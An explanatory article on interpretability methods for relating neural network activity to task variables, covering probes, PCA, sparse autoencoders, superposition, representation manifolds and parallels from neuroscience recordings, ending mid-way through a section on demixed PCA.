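# Mapping neural network activity to task variables when the basic units are unknown

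## Reading a network whose basic elements are unknown

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output by computing a series of long lists of numbers. Interpretability research tries to find out what these numbers represent. Researchers often look for a specific quantity in a language model's lists, such as the length of the current line of text so far, a date, or a degree of belief. Such a quantity is a task variable, meaning that the task or the input defines it and the researcher can state its value at every moment.

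There is no agreed list of parts for a neural network, as there is for a radio, where an engineer can recognize a resistor and follow the signal from part to part. Some researchers therefore look for the parts first. Others study how the activity as a whole changes with the task variable and leave the parts for later.

### Activation vectors and the residual stream

A network computes in stages called layers, which typically contain many neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. Training adjusts the weights. In a layer with three neurons, some input might produce the values 0.2, 1.5 and 0. The list of numbers a network holds at one layer and one moment is called an activation vector. Researchers treat it as a point in a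 space with one axis per number, just as three numbers can specify a point in a room. Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. Distances, angles and directions in a space with that many axes, though impossible to picture, work much as they do in the room.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the description of it on which later work builds. Each layer adds something to the stream and overwrites nothing. For layer i and token j, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the step in a form that comes to this:

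r(i, j) = r(i−1, j) + attention(i, j) + MLP(i, j)

The attention term brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) term comes from a block of neurons that works on one token at a time. For example, if the stream had only two coordinates and started at (1, 0), adding (0, 2) from attention and (1, −1) from the MLP would move it to (2, 1).

The individual coordinates of this stream should have no special meaning, since in theory one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same behaviour. In practice, some coordinates stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its adjustments coordinate by coordinate. There is more reason to examine individual axes inside the MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on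 each neuron separately.

### Probes, principal components and dictionaries

A probe is a model that a researcher fits to predict a task variable from activation vectors. The linear kind computes ŷ = w·a + b, where a is the activation vector and the weights w pick out one direction in the space. Suppose the question is whether activity carries the number of words in the sentence so far. The researcher records activation vectors at a few thousand tokens, notes the true count at each, chooses w and b to make the squared errors small, and then tries the probe on fresh text. The usual score is R-squared:

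R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

R² compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average, ȳ. If the true counts are 2, 4 and 6 and the probe predicts 3, 4 and 5, its squared errors add up to 2. Always guessing the average gives 8, so R² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

A probe may score poorly only because the researcher chose the wrong variable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified pieces as black or white were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes that classified them as "my piece" or "your piece" reached 99%.

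Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no task variable. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue gives the variance along its direction. The points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) lie on one line, so one component accounts for all their variance. Points spread around a circle need two components, even though the angle alone is enough to locate each point. A component with large variance is not necessarily important. Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues (2022) warn in *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* that the most active neurons in brain recordings also tend to vary the most, which can bias the components towards them.

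A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides candidate basic units by learning to approximate each activation vector a as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It first computes a long list of coefficients, f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc), where σ keeps them non-negative and mostly zero. It then reconstructs the vector as â = W_dec f + b_dec, where the columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λS(f), the reconstruction error plus a penalty on using many coefficients. For a sentence about a blue square, an SAE that cleanly separates colour from shape might assign 1.2 to a "blue" direction, 0.9 to a "square" direction and zero to thousands of others.

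### What would count as a basic element

A primitive unit is a supposed basic element of a network's computation, such as a neuron, direction, subspace or circuit. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal set of units. The set would be unique, in that no other set would do as well, it would cover everything the network computes, and none of its units could be split into smaller ones.

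Neurons were the obvious candidates for the basic elements, but researchers soon found that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, in which the network encodes several variables in one activation vector as a sum of their separate representations. It can encode more variables this way than it has neurons. For example, suppose two neurons encode three variables using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. If only the first variable is on, the vector is (1, 0). Projecting it onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a threshold at zero correctly identifies the active variable. If the first two are on together, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and their projections drop to 0.5 each. If all three are on, the sum is zero, the same as when none are on. The scheme therefore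 works only when few variables are active at once. The first neuron responds to all three variables, so studying it alone would reveal no single meaning.

Work from 2026 has made the case against neurons less one-sided. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce almost perfectly how Llama-3.1-8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. An account in SAE directions needed at least as many units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are sparse learned replacements for an MLP block. Many of the features were effectively single neurons. The texts that activate a neuron most strongly have about as much in common as those that activate a transcoder feature, but texts from across the neuron's whole activation range have less in common. Neurons were also poor at detecting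 very specific patterns. For common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none.

In the largest search so far, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) used ten million prompts to find groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together. One group of six makes the model prefer words that start with a vowel after "an". Removing these six changes the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99 (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, zero if they agree). Keeping them, along with four neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts, and deleting the other 86,000 or so in the same layers gives a median of only 0.053. But groups of this kind explained the contribution of even one layer on just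 10.3% of new prompts. On the other prompts, the model may depend on computations that no small group of neurons carries out, or the search may have missed the groups.

The directions in an SAE's dictionary also depend on the dictionary's size. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Larger dictionaries contained directions for things that smaller ones had missed, so the smaller ones were incomplete. The larger dictionaries also contained directions for combinations of simpler features. Six directions are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but a large dictionary can use fewer active coefficients by learning all nine combinations, such as "blue square". A direction for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a size that suits the task,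 which is sensible but implies that the method has not found the network's basic units.

Single directions may be too small to be the basic units. Lee and colleagues list variables that lie on circles, such as days of the week, and others that lie on spirals. Goodfire, an interpretability company, splits activations into subspaces of several dimensions and reports that most concepts in the vision models it studied are multidimensional. The essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the more basic assumption that every atom of a network stands for one thing that a person can understand in isolation.

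### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Goodfire, has argued that there may be no single dictionary to find, even in a network where every variable is a plain number with its own direction. He separates three assumptions about the features that a network works with:

- Each feature i is a single number c_i(x) for an input x.
- Projecting the activation vector onto a direction f_i approximately recovers that number: c_i(x) ≈ f_i·a(x).
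- The activation vector is the sum of all the features, each times its direction: a(x) = Σ c_i(x) f_i.

The sum does not follow from the projections, though he thinks many people assume it does. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) similarly distinguishes features that a network embeds linearly from features that can be decoded linearly. If only k of m features are active at a time, classical results guarantee that on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough to store them, but this guarantee assumes a nonlinear decoder and does not cover plain projection.

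Bushnaq's counterexample is an imaginary language model that represents a thousand animals, each as a direction in the same fifty-dimensional subspace. Fifty attribute directions, such as furriness, size and tail length, span that subspace, so "elephant" is a particular mixture of attributes. If all directions have length one and the attributes are at right angles to each other, a typical attribute has a coefficient of about 1/√50, or 0.14, in the elephant mixture. Two unrelated animals overlap by about the same amount, which is small enough for a projection to distinguish an elephant from a parrot.

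Some of the model's circuits use the animal directions, for example to retrieve facts about elephants. Others use the attribute directions, for example to infer that a furry animal in the room may trigger people's allergies. The "size" direction also applies to houses and economies. Since circuits depend on both sets of directions, the model uses all 1,050 features in its computations.

The activation vector a equals a sum over the thousand animal features alone, a = Σ c_i f_i, and also a sum over the fifty attribute features alone, a = Σ c′_j f′_j. If one dictionary contains all 1,050 features and each has its true value as its coefficient, the sum is 2a instead of a.

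Describing the vector using only animals or only attributes makes half of the model unreadable. With animals, the fact lookups are simple, but the circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections, one from each animal. With attributes, the size circuit is simple, but a circuit that recognises a cat has fifty connections. Using both sets and halving every coefficient gives the correct sum but makes the circuits harder to read. The elephant circuit now gets half of its input from the "elephant" entry and the other half from fifty attribute entries that contribute about a hundredth each. A better encoder would not help, because no coefficients can both add up to the vector and equal the numbers that the circuits read.

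A commenter on Bushnaq's post objected that the attributes are the real base units. If an elephant is only its attributes, the model cannot distinguish a tiny, furry, pink elephant without a trunk from a rabbit with the same properties. A real elephant feature would need a label direction that is independent of size and colour. Without one, "elephant" is just a frequent combination of attributes, and listing it in a dictionary is the "blue square" mistake.

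Bushnaq conceded part of this. His model has no separate label, and its elephants can't take arbitrary attribute values. It can still add "tiny" to "elephant", with some interference, and he doesn't find it odd if a cute rabbit then comes out slightly cuter than "cute" alone. His main answer was that units should make a network understandable. Any network can be described completely in terms of its neurons, but that description is hopeless to read. Certain mixtures of attributes have circuits devoted to them, and a diagram drawn in attributes hides those circuits among its connections. He also offered a variant with a hundred dimensions, fifty for attributes and fifty for arbitrary identity, where he expected the same problem, though he had not checked it carefully.

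Another commenter imagined training the model further on the Scrabble score of each animal's name. Old circuits would still check for the old bundle of attributes, while new circuits would check for a bundle that includes the score, so the two would share nothing that could properly be called "elephant". Bushnaq replied that ordinary feature directions can drift during training in the same way.

The commenters have a point if a unit is whatever can vary independently of the rest. But for someone who wants to know what a network does with its activity, Bushnaq has the better argument, because the circuits determine the output. He built his example by hand, however, and doesn't have a real case. He thinks such cases are common because a language model contains many circuits with no evident reason to share a basis. That is plausible, though he called it a guess.

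His remedy is to start with the weights, split them into simple circuits, and see which directions those circuits read and write. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method breaks the weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original, so that any one input needs only a few pieces and the rest can be removed in any combination. This holds only up to a point. A 20-step search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces produced a divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions, and a 320-step search produced a divergence of 40.2.

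### Leaving the units open

A researcher with one task variable in mind need not wait for this to be settled. Take size in the animal model. Collect activation vectors from many texts in which the size of the animal is known, and look at where they fall. Whether the true dictionary contains "size" or "elephant" makes no difference to where they fall. If one rotates the axes of the space, the distances between vectors stay the same, and so do the angles, the variances that PCA reports and the R² of an ordinary linear probe. Claims that rest on these quantities commit nobody to a list of units. As the variable takes all its values, the vectors trace a curve or a surface, the representation manifold. (Some methods arrive at such curves from the other side, by grouping SAE features.)

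The drawback of this freedom is that finding size with a probe doesn't establish that the model has a circuit for it. If the model had no such circuit and only looked up facts about particular animals, the vectors would lie exactly where they did before, and a probe would find size in them just as easily. The researcher must also still choose which layer and token position to examine.

Neuroscientists reached this approach earlier and for much the same reason. For decades they recorded one cell at a time and asked what made it fire. As electrodes and microscopes came to cover hundreds or thousands of cells, many cells turned out to have mixed selectivity, responding to several variables at once, and lists of single-cell preferences explained less and less. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) reviews the approach that replaced this one-cell-at-a-time method. It treats the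 whole population's activity at each moment as a point in a state space with one axis per neuron, and studies the shapes that the points form. In practice, as Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues describe it, the data are a table of N neurons by T moments, and a method such as PCA reduces the N axes to a few that people can plot.

In mice, the activity of the cells that signal head direction lies on a ring, and the position on the ring corresponds to the direction the animal faces. During non-REM sleep, the activity leaves the ring. Chung and Abbott also describe macaques that had to turn a pedal through several cycles. Activity in the primary motor cortex followed the same loop on each cycle. In the supplementary motor area, which helps to sequence movements, activity followed a helix, with the height corresponding to the cycle number. Artificial recurrent networks, which update a single state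 step by step, also developed a helix when they had to keep track of the cycles.

Artificial networks are in some ways easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every neuron without noise and rerun the same input with one number changed. They also inherited neuroscience's vocabulary, including the loose use of "manifold" for almost any low-dimensional shape, along with a confusion about what the points on a plotted curve are.

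### Trajectories and curves of averages

The helix in the supplementary motor area is a trajectory, meaning an ordered series of activation vectors from one run. Researchers often average repeated runs to reduce noise, but the points stay in time order. A transformer's residual stream r(i, j) is indexed by layer i and token j, so it has two kinds of trajectory. One follows a fixed layer across the tokens of the text. The other follows a fixed token up through the layers, and the difference between neighbouring points is exactly what one layer added. A recurrent network's trajectory is indexed by time step.

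A recurrent network computes each state from the previous one. A transformer doesn't compute a token's layer 10 vector from the previous token's layer 10 vector, because attention at layer 10 uses the output of layer 9. A token's layer 10 vector can affect later tokens only from layer 11 upwards. A smooth path across tokens at one layer therefore doesn't imply that the network computes each point from the one before.

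Many published curves join averages over separate inputs, so they are not trajectories. To make such a curve for the days of the month, a researcher might take 200 sentences for each date from the 1st to the 31st, average the activation vectors at the date word for each date, and join the 31 averages in calendar order. No single run visits these points in order, so a model that reads "the 14th" has not just passed through the point for "the 13th". Research on how a language model counts the characters in a line has also relied on such averages.

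Averaging removes the effect of whatever else varies between the sentences, but it can also produce points that the network's activity never reaches. If half of the vectors for some value sit at +1 on an axis and half at −1, their average is 0, where there are no vectors. Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues note that averaging over trials has misled people about single neurons, and the same thing can happen with whole populations. For example, if the activity jumps from 0 to 1 in each of ten runs, but at a different token each time, the average rises in ten equal steps, although the activity didn't rise gradually in any of the runs.

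## What it means for activity to track a variable

Suppose a language model is writing text in lines of at most 80 characters, and a researcher reports that it tracks the length of the current line. The report could mean any of four things:

- The length is decodable: a probe can predict it from activation vectors on new text.
- The lengths are ordered: their vectors lie along a continuous curve, with 41 between 40 and 42. For a variable with two parts, such as a place on a map, the curve becomes a surface.
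- Activity moves along the curve within a single run as the line grows.
- The network uses the position on the curve in later computation, for example to choose when to start a new line.

Decodability, order and movement together do not imply that a network uses a variable. For example, we could add a block of neurons to any network, with incoming weights that compute the line length exactly and outgoing weights that are all zero. The length would be decodable from the block, its values would lie in order, and the block's activity would move as the line grew, but deleting the block would not change any output. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar hypothetical brain area. Activity spills over into it from a neighbouring area, so it carries information about the stimulus and even about the animal's response,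 but it has no role in producing the response.

Decodability is the weakest of the four claims, and it means very little if the probe can be arbitrarily powerful. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, the vectors a language model computes from a sentence contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. A strong enough probe could therefore decode from the vectors whatever it could decode from the text. Success with a linear probe is more informative because it shows that a weighted sum of a vector's entries is enough to decode the property.

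A variable can also be decodable from activity that doesn't preserve its order. Suppose a network assigns a random vector to each of the 80 line lengths. In a space with thousands of dimensions, these vectors are all about equally far apart, so 41 is no closer to 42 than to 7. A linear probe can still fit all 80 lengths and do well on new text, but it fails on lengths the researcher left out of the fit, so leaving some out is a useful check.

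Published studies often find activity vectors arranged in the order of a variable without any single run moving through that order. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, examined GPT-2 Small's vectors for the years 1900 to 1999. They linked each vector to its nearest neighbours and ranked the vectors by their distance along these links from the average vector for 1900. The rank correlation with the true order was over 0.99, although no single run of the model moved through the sequence of years.

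In *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, Bi and Zhou (2019) trained a recurrent network of 256 units to reproduce the interval between two pulses, and its activity shows both cases. Between the pulses, activity followed almost the same path in every run, so its position on the path gave the elapsed time. The network then had to remember the interval through a delay. By the end of the delay, the states for different intervals lay in order along a nearly straight curve. Each run had only one interval to remember, so its activity did not move along this curve, and it slowed down as the delay went on.

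Activity may change with a variable before the network uses that variable. In *Task-Parametrized Dynamics*, Jarne, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to respond after a learned delay and penalised any output before then. Activity kept changing during the delay but lined up with the output weights only near the decision. Requiring activity to affect the output at the same moment is therefore too strict a test of use. Use may also depend on the task, since a model could rely on line length in wrapped text and ignore it elsewhere. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criterion, under which information counts as used only relative to a particular task, and objects that such a criterion makes claims about representation less general.

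### Representation manifolds and their dimensions

Modell (2026) formalizes the ordering claim in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*. Let Z be the set of values the variable can take, and let φ be a map from Z to the activation space ℝᵖ. If φ is continuous and injective, its image M = φ(Z) is a representation manifold. Continuity means that small changes in the value produce small changes in the vector, and injectivity means that no two values share a vector.

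If Z is also compact (roughly, bounded and including its end points), the inverse map from M back to Z is continuous too. M and Z then have the same topology, so M is a curve with two ends if Z is an interval and a closed loop if Z is a circle. Without compactness, the inverse can be discontinuous. For example, the hours from 0 up to but not including 24 map continuously and injectively onto a circle, but this puts 23:59 next to 0:00, though they are at opposite ends of Z. If a variable has finitely many values, any map from it is continuous, regardless of how the values are ordered, which is why Modell and colleagues needed a rank correlation for the years.

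Activation vectors seldom lie on M itself, because they also encode other things. With superposition, a vector is x = φ(z) + η(ξ), where ξ stands for everything else in the input. Averaging over inputs with the same z gives:

E[x | z] = φ(z) + E[η(ξ) | z]

If ξ is independent of z, as Modell assumes, the last term is constant and the averages trace M, shifted by a fixed amount. But in ordinary text, longer lines contain more words, so the last term changes with z and the curve of averages reflects both line length and word count.

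A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous variables that can specify a point on it. Its extrinsic dimension, or embedding dimension, is the number of dimensions it occupies in the activation space. In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) use the example of a ring, which has an intrinsic dimension of one because one angle specifies a point on it. Its extrinsic dimension is two if it is flat and three or more if it is warped. The head-direction ring in mice is warped. In mice navigating a space, activity in the hippocampus lay near a manifold with about three intrinsic dimensions and a much larger extrinsic dimension. Only two of the intrinsic dimensions corresponded to location.

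Principal component analysis estimates the extrinsic dimension, usually by counting the components needed to explain a chosen share of the variance, such as 80%. A plot of only a few components can miss some of the dimensions. In the language model Mistral 7B, the vectors for months and days of the week look circular when plotted on two components, but Modell and colleagues found that they also vary along a third.

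The extra dimensions may be useful because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums. Suppose a variable z ranges from 0 to 1. If activity encodes z along a straight line, a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with z. If activity encodes z along the curve (z, z²), a weighted sum can also compute z − z², which is largest at z = 0.5 and so picks out the middle values. Each further power of z needs another dimension. Modell and colleagues offer this as a working hypothesis about why the curves bend. Jazayeri and Ostojic similarly propose that intrinsic dimension reflects what information is present, and that extrinsic dimension reflects how a circuit processes it. However, they see no reason to assume that a brain uses the linear decoders that experimenters apply.

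### Which findings depend on the choice of axes

Stretching the axes, unlike rotating them, changes many of the usual measurements. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, explain why one might want to ignore stretching as well. If a layer's output goes straight into a weighted sum, one can multiply the output by any invertible matrix A and the next weights by A⁻¹, and the network will compute exactly the same function. (This doesn't quite hold for a transformer's residual stream, which normally passes through a step that rescales each vector by its overall size.)

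The best R² an ordinary linear probe can achieve stays the same under any such change, because a probe with weights w on the old vectors makes the same predictions as a probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw on the new ones. With a penalty on large weights, the two probes are no longer equivalent, because the new weights may be larger or smaller than the old ones.

The shape of an encoding can also change. Suppose an angle θ takes all values equally often and is encoded as (cos θ, sin θ), which traces a circle. Tripling the first coordinate turns the circle into an ellipse. Cubing that coordinate instead gives a pinched loop, which no linear change of axes can produce, although the deformation is continuous and has a continuous inverse.

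| | Circle (cos θ, sin θ) | Ellipse (3 cos θ, sin θ) | Pinched loop (cos³ θ, sin θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of a linear probe for cos θ | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Variance on the first principal component | 50% | 90% | 62% |
| Distance between the points for 45° and 135° | 1.41 | 4.24 | 0.71 |
| Angle between the vectors for 45° and 135° | 90° | 143° | 53° |
| Topology | Closed loop | Closed loop | Closed loop |

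Under the 80% rule, the circle has an extrinsic dimension of two and the ellipse has one, even though both carry the same information and a suitable next layer would treat them identically. Position on either shape determines θ completely, but a linear probe for θ, measured from 0 to 2π, reaches an R² of only 0.61 because no weighted sum of the coordinates matches θ all the way round.

Stretching an axis also changes lengths along the curve. Equal steps in θ cover equal lengths of the circle, but on the ellipse a small step near 90° covers three times the length of an equal step near 0°. Modell and colleagues prove that lengths along a manifold are proportional to distances between the values it encodes if the cosine of the angle between nearby vectors depends on those distances in a specific way. Stretching an axis can break this proportionality while keeping the values in the same order.

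Less robust measurements also matter. Kornblith and colleagues point out that training is sensitive to scale, because gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the data vary most. They also found similar large principal components in networks trained from different random starting weights. And they prove that a similarity measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation becomes uninformative once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. Probes have the same weakness, so one fitted to 31 date averages in a 4,096-dimensional space will normally reach an R² of 1 whatever numbers the researcher assigns to the dates.

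### Elapsed time in a random network

Elapsed time is a hard case for these definitions. The activity of a reservoir network, which is a recurrent network with random connections, can change for a long time without repeating. If it goes through the same sequence of states on every run, each moment has its own state, and a linear probe can decode how much time has passed, even if no task requires that information.

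The path also satisfies the formal definition of a representation manifold. Time from 0 to some end point T is a compact interval, the state changes continuously, and the map from time to state is injective as long as the path never returns to an earlier state. In a network with no outside input, each state determines what follows, so a path that returned to an earlier state would repeat forever. Any repeatable path that doesn't cycle or stop therefore makes time decodable and ordered, and its activity moves along the manifold by definition, whether or not any later computation uses the time.

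Untrained transformers behave in a similar way. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, showed that a transformer with random, frozen weights and no built-in position signal still encodes each token's position strongly. Attention in such a network roughly averages over all tokens so far, and averages of more vectors vary less, so the variance shrinks along the text. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) describes another trace of position in random networks: neighbouring tokens have similar vectors from the first attention layer onwards. This is what one would expect if the vectors are running averages, since the averages of the first 50 and the first 51 tokens are nearly equal. (Random walks can also produce smooth, ordered curves.)

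### Time signals in monkeys during delays

Neuroscientists can test whether brains work like reservoir networks, because if they do, time should be decodable from neural activity whether or not the animal needs it. In *Delay activity dynamics*, Cueva, Marcos and colleagues compared this model with two others. In the second, an attractor network, activity settles at a fixed point that stores a memory, after which it no longer encodes time. In the third, activity drifts along a simple, low-dimensional path that can encode both the memory and the time.

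They analysed recordings from four experiments with monkeys. Two did not require the animals to keep time. In one, a monkey saw a picture and learned to expect either a reward or nothing 1.5 seconds later. In the other, it felt two vibrations 3 or 6 seconds apart and reported which had the higher frequency. In the remaining two experiments, the monkeys had to keep time, either to reproduce an interval or to judge which of two stimuli lasted longer.

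Cueva and colleagues divided each delay into 100-millisecond bins and trained a classifier on every pair of bins to tell which one a pattern of firing rates came from. They then combined these classifiers to estimate the time of each pattern in held-out trials, and used the spread of the errors as the timing uncertainty. For about half a second after each picture disappeared, time decoding was nearly perfect, probably because neurons were still responding to the picture. It then fell almost to chance, but the expected reward remained decodable, so noise alone can't explain the loss. In the vibration task, moments more than a second apart were distinguishable. Time estimates were more precise in the two tasks that required timing.

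Two further tests counted against the reservoir model. When Cueva and colleagues subtracted each neuron's steady upward or downward trend, time decoding in the monkeys fell almost to chance. After the same subtraction, time could still be decoded accurately from a random network stabilised to make its path repeatable. Cueva and colleagues also counted how many dimensions the path had occupied by each moment, keeping only those that helped to predict held-out trials. The count rose steadily in the random network, but in the monkeys it rose for about half a second and then nearly levelled off. A very slow reservoir might also occupy few dimensions over a few seconds, but it would not easily produce the fast changes at the start.

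The results are good evidence that brains don't encode time merely because their activity keeps changing. They are weaker evidence that the monkeys used the signal, because the experiments also differed in their stimuli, delays and recorded brain areas. However, in two recordings that both came from the prefrontal cortex, the time signal was again more precise in the task that required it. *Learning enhances encoding of time and temporal surprise* compares mice within a single task. Neurons in the sensory cortex predicted elapsed time better in trained mice than in untrained mice or mice that had only been exposed to the stimuli repeatedly.

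The movement of activity within a single trial is less certain than the results suggest. Cueva and colleagues constructed their trials by resampling recordings of single neurons, so a test "trial" could combine neurons recorded on different occasions. This procedure would hide any shared variation in speed, such as all of a monkey's neurons running slightly fast on one trial and slightly slow on the next.

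It is also hard to know that an animal doesn't need a variable. When Cueva and colleagues trained an artificial network on the vibration task, it stored the first frequency at fixed points and showed no drift. It developed a time signal like the monkeys' only when the researchers added an output that had to anticipate the second vibration. Bi and Zhou likewise found stronger time signals when delays had a fixed length than when they varied unpredictably. *Hippocampal sequences represent working memory and implicit timing* describes mice that learned which smell went with which delay, although the task didn't require it, and became less accurate when the delay broke the pattern. But a need for timing doesn't explain every time signal. Bi and Zhou also increased time's share of the variance just by making the stimuli more alike, which left less variance for the stimuli to explain.

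### From "activity varies with z" to "the network tracks z"

The full argument has six premises, and each can fail while those before it hold.

1. A probe predicts z on new data. This fails if the good fit came from having more dimensions than examples, or if nearly identical passages appeared in both the training and test sets. With a powerful probe, success may also mean that the probe itself computed z from other information in the vectors.

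2. The activity depends on z itself. This fails if it depends only on something that accompanies z. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, a researcher looks for neurons that represent the ripeness of apples, but riper apples also tend to be redder. They measure sensitivity as I(s; r)/H(s), the share of the uncertainty about a feature s that the response r removes. Suppose half of the apples are ripe, 90% of the ripe ones are red, and 90% of the unripe ones are green. A response that registers only colour has a sensitivity to ripeness of 0.53. Among apples of one colour, its sensitivity to ripeness is zero. The equivalent check for line length is to compare lines that have the same number of words but different numbers of characters.

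3. The values of z lie in order on a continuous curve or surface. A two-dimensional plot can make a tangled curve look simple, and averaging can place points where no activity occurs. With few values, a smooth line drawn through them may owe its shape to the plotting method.

4. Activity moves along the curve as z changes within a run. Curves made from separate inputs can't establish this. Neither can a variable that only ever increases, because elapsed time and token position increase with it. Line length is a better test case, since it returns to zero at every new line. Activity that follows it should return too, while activity that follows token position should carry on.

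5. Later computation depends on the position. This fails for the block with zero outgoing weights, and whenever activity and output merely share a cause. As Pohl and colleagues put it, "use implies causality", so the best evidence is an intervention that changes the activity and leaves the input alone. Even if the network uses z, it may read a different direction from the one a probe found.

6. Changing the position has the effect that changing z would have. Almost any large disturbance alters a network's output, so a change alone is not enough. If a researcher moves the activity from the point for 40 characters to the point for 60, the model should break the line about 20 characters sooner. Experiments on monkeys judging the direction of moving dots show why the kind of effect matters. Stimulating neurons in the middle temporal area shifted the reported direction towards the one those neurons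 preferred. Stimulating the lateral intraparietal area changed how quickly the monkeys reported a particular direction. Pohl and colleagues therefore interpret the first area as representing the direction of motion and the second as representing the strength of the evidence for it.

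## Mapping a variable that is named in advance

If a researcher has already named the variable, its known values can guide the search for a curve. Every supervised method starts with activation vectors from one layer, each labeled with the true value of z.

### Averages and their principal components

The simplest method averages the activation vectors for each value of z and then applies PCA to the averages instead of the individual vectors. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) uses this method for variables with ordered values. It counts the components needed to explain 90% of the variance among the averages and measures the angle between each pair of averages.

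Averaging matters because PCA on individual vectors finds whatever varies most. Suppose z moves the activity along one axis with a variance of 1, while the topic of the text moves it along another with a variance of 25. PCA on the individual vectors puts topic first. If topic is unrelated to z and there are 200 sentences for each value of z, averaging cuts the variance due to topic to 25/200, or 0.125, so z comes first.

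However, the individual vectors are as scattered as before, and a typical one lies about five units from the curve of averages. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* warns that single tokens may not lie almost on a line even when their averages do. The number of values also limits how many dimensions an analysis of the averages can find. For the seven days of the week, the limit is six.

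### A classifier for each range of values

Another method divides z into bins and trains a linear classifier to predict which bin z falls in. Each bin k has its own weights, which give it a score w_k·a + b_k, and the classifier converts the scores into probabilities. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026) develops the general version, linear field probing, in which the weights are a function of z. It proves that the shape the weights trace as z varies determines which functions of z a linear probe can read.

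In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, its predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution, so it had in effect estimated the mean. They trained a classifier at each layer to tell nine means apart, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with the standard deviation fixed at 100. The classifiers were right 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last, compared with 11% for guessing.

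The relations between the classifiers matter more than their accuracy, because nine unrelated vectors could also be accurate. Classifiers for neighbouring means had similar weights, and Sarfati and colleagues could estimate the weights for 350 from those for 300 and 400 without training on 350. Classifiers for cats, dogs and horses would have no such pattern. A classifier trained to separate 300 from 350 also did steadily worse on pairs further along the range, which they interpret as a sign of curvature. That inference requires adjusting the threshold for each pair, because a threshold of 325 can't separate 650 from 700 even if the means lie on a straight line. Averages of the activations also traced a curve, and *belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced it in the same model.

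The best direction for reading a variable often differs from the direction in which the variable moves the activity, so the classifier weights do not show the shape of that curve. Suppose the activation vector is (z + ξ, ξ), where ξ is unrelated to z. Increasing z moves the vector along (1, 0), but the best way to read z is to subtract the second coordinate from the first, using the weights (1, −1). These two directions are 45 degrees apart, so a researcher who plotted only the weights would misjudge where the activity lies.

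### Demixed PCA

Researchers can often name more than one variable in advance. In the vibration task described earlier, both the first frequency and the monkey's decision affect neural activity. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) describes a two-step method for separating such effects.

The method first splits each neuron's activity into averages. Suppose that at some moment a neuron fires at these rates:

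| | Decision: left | Decision: right |
|---|---|---|
| Low frequency | 10 | 14 |
| High frequency | 20 | 24 |

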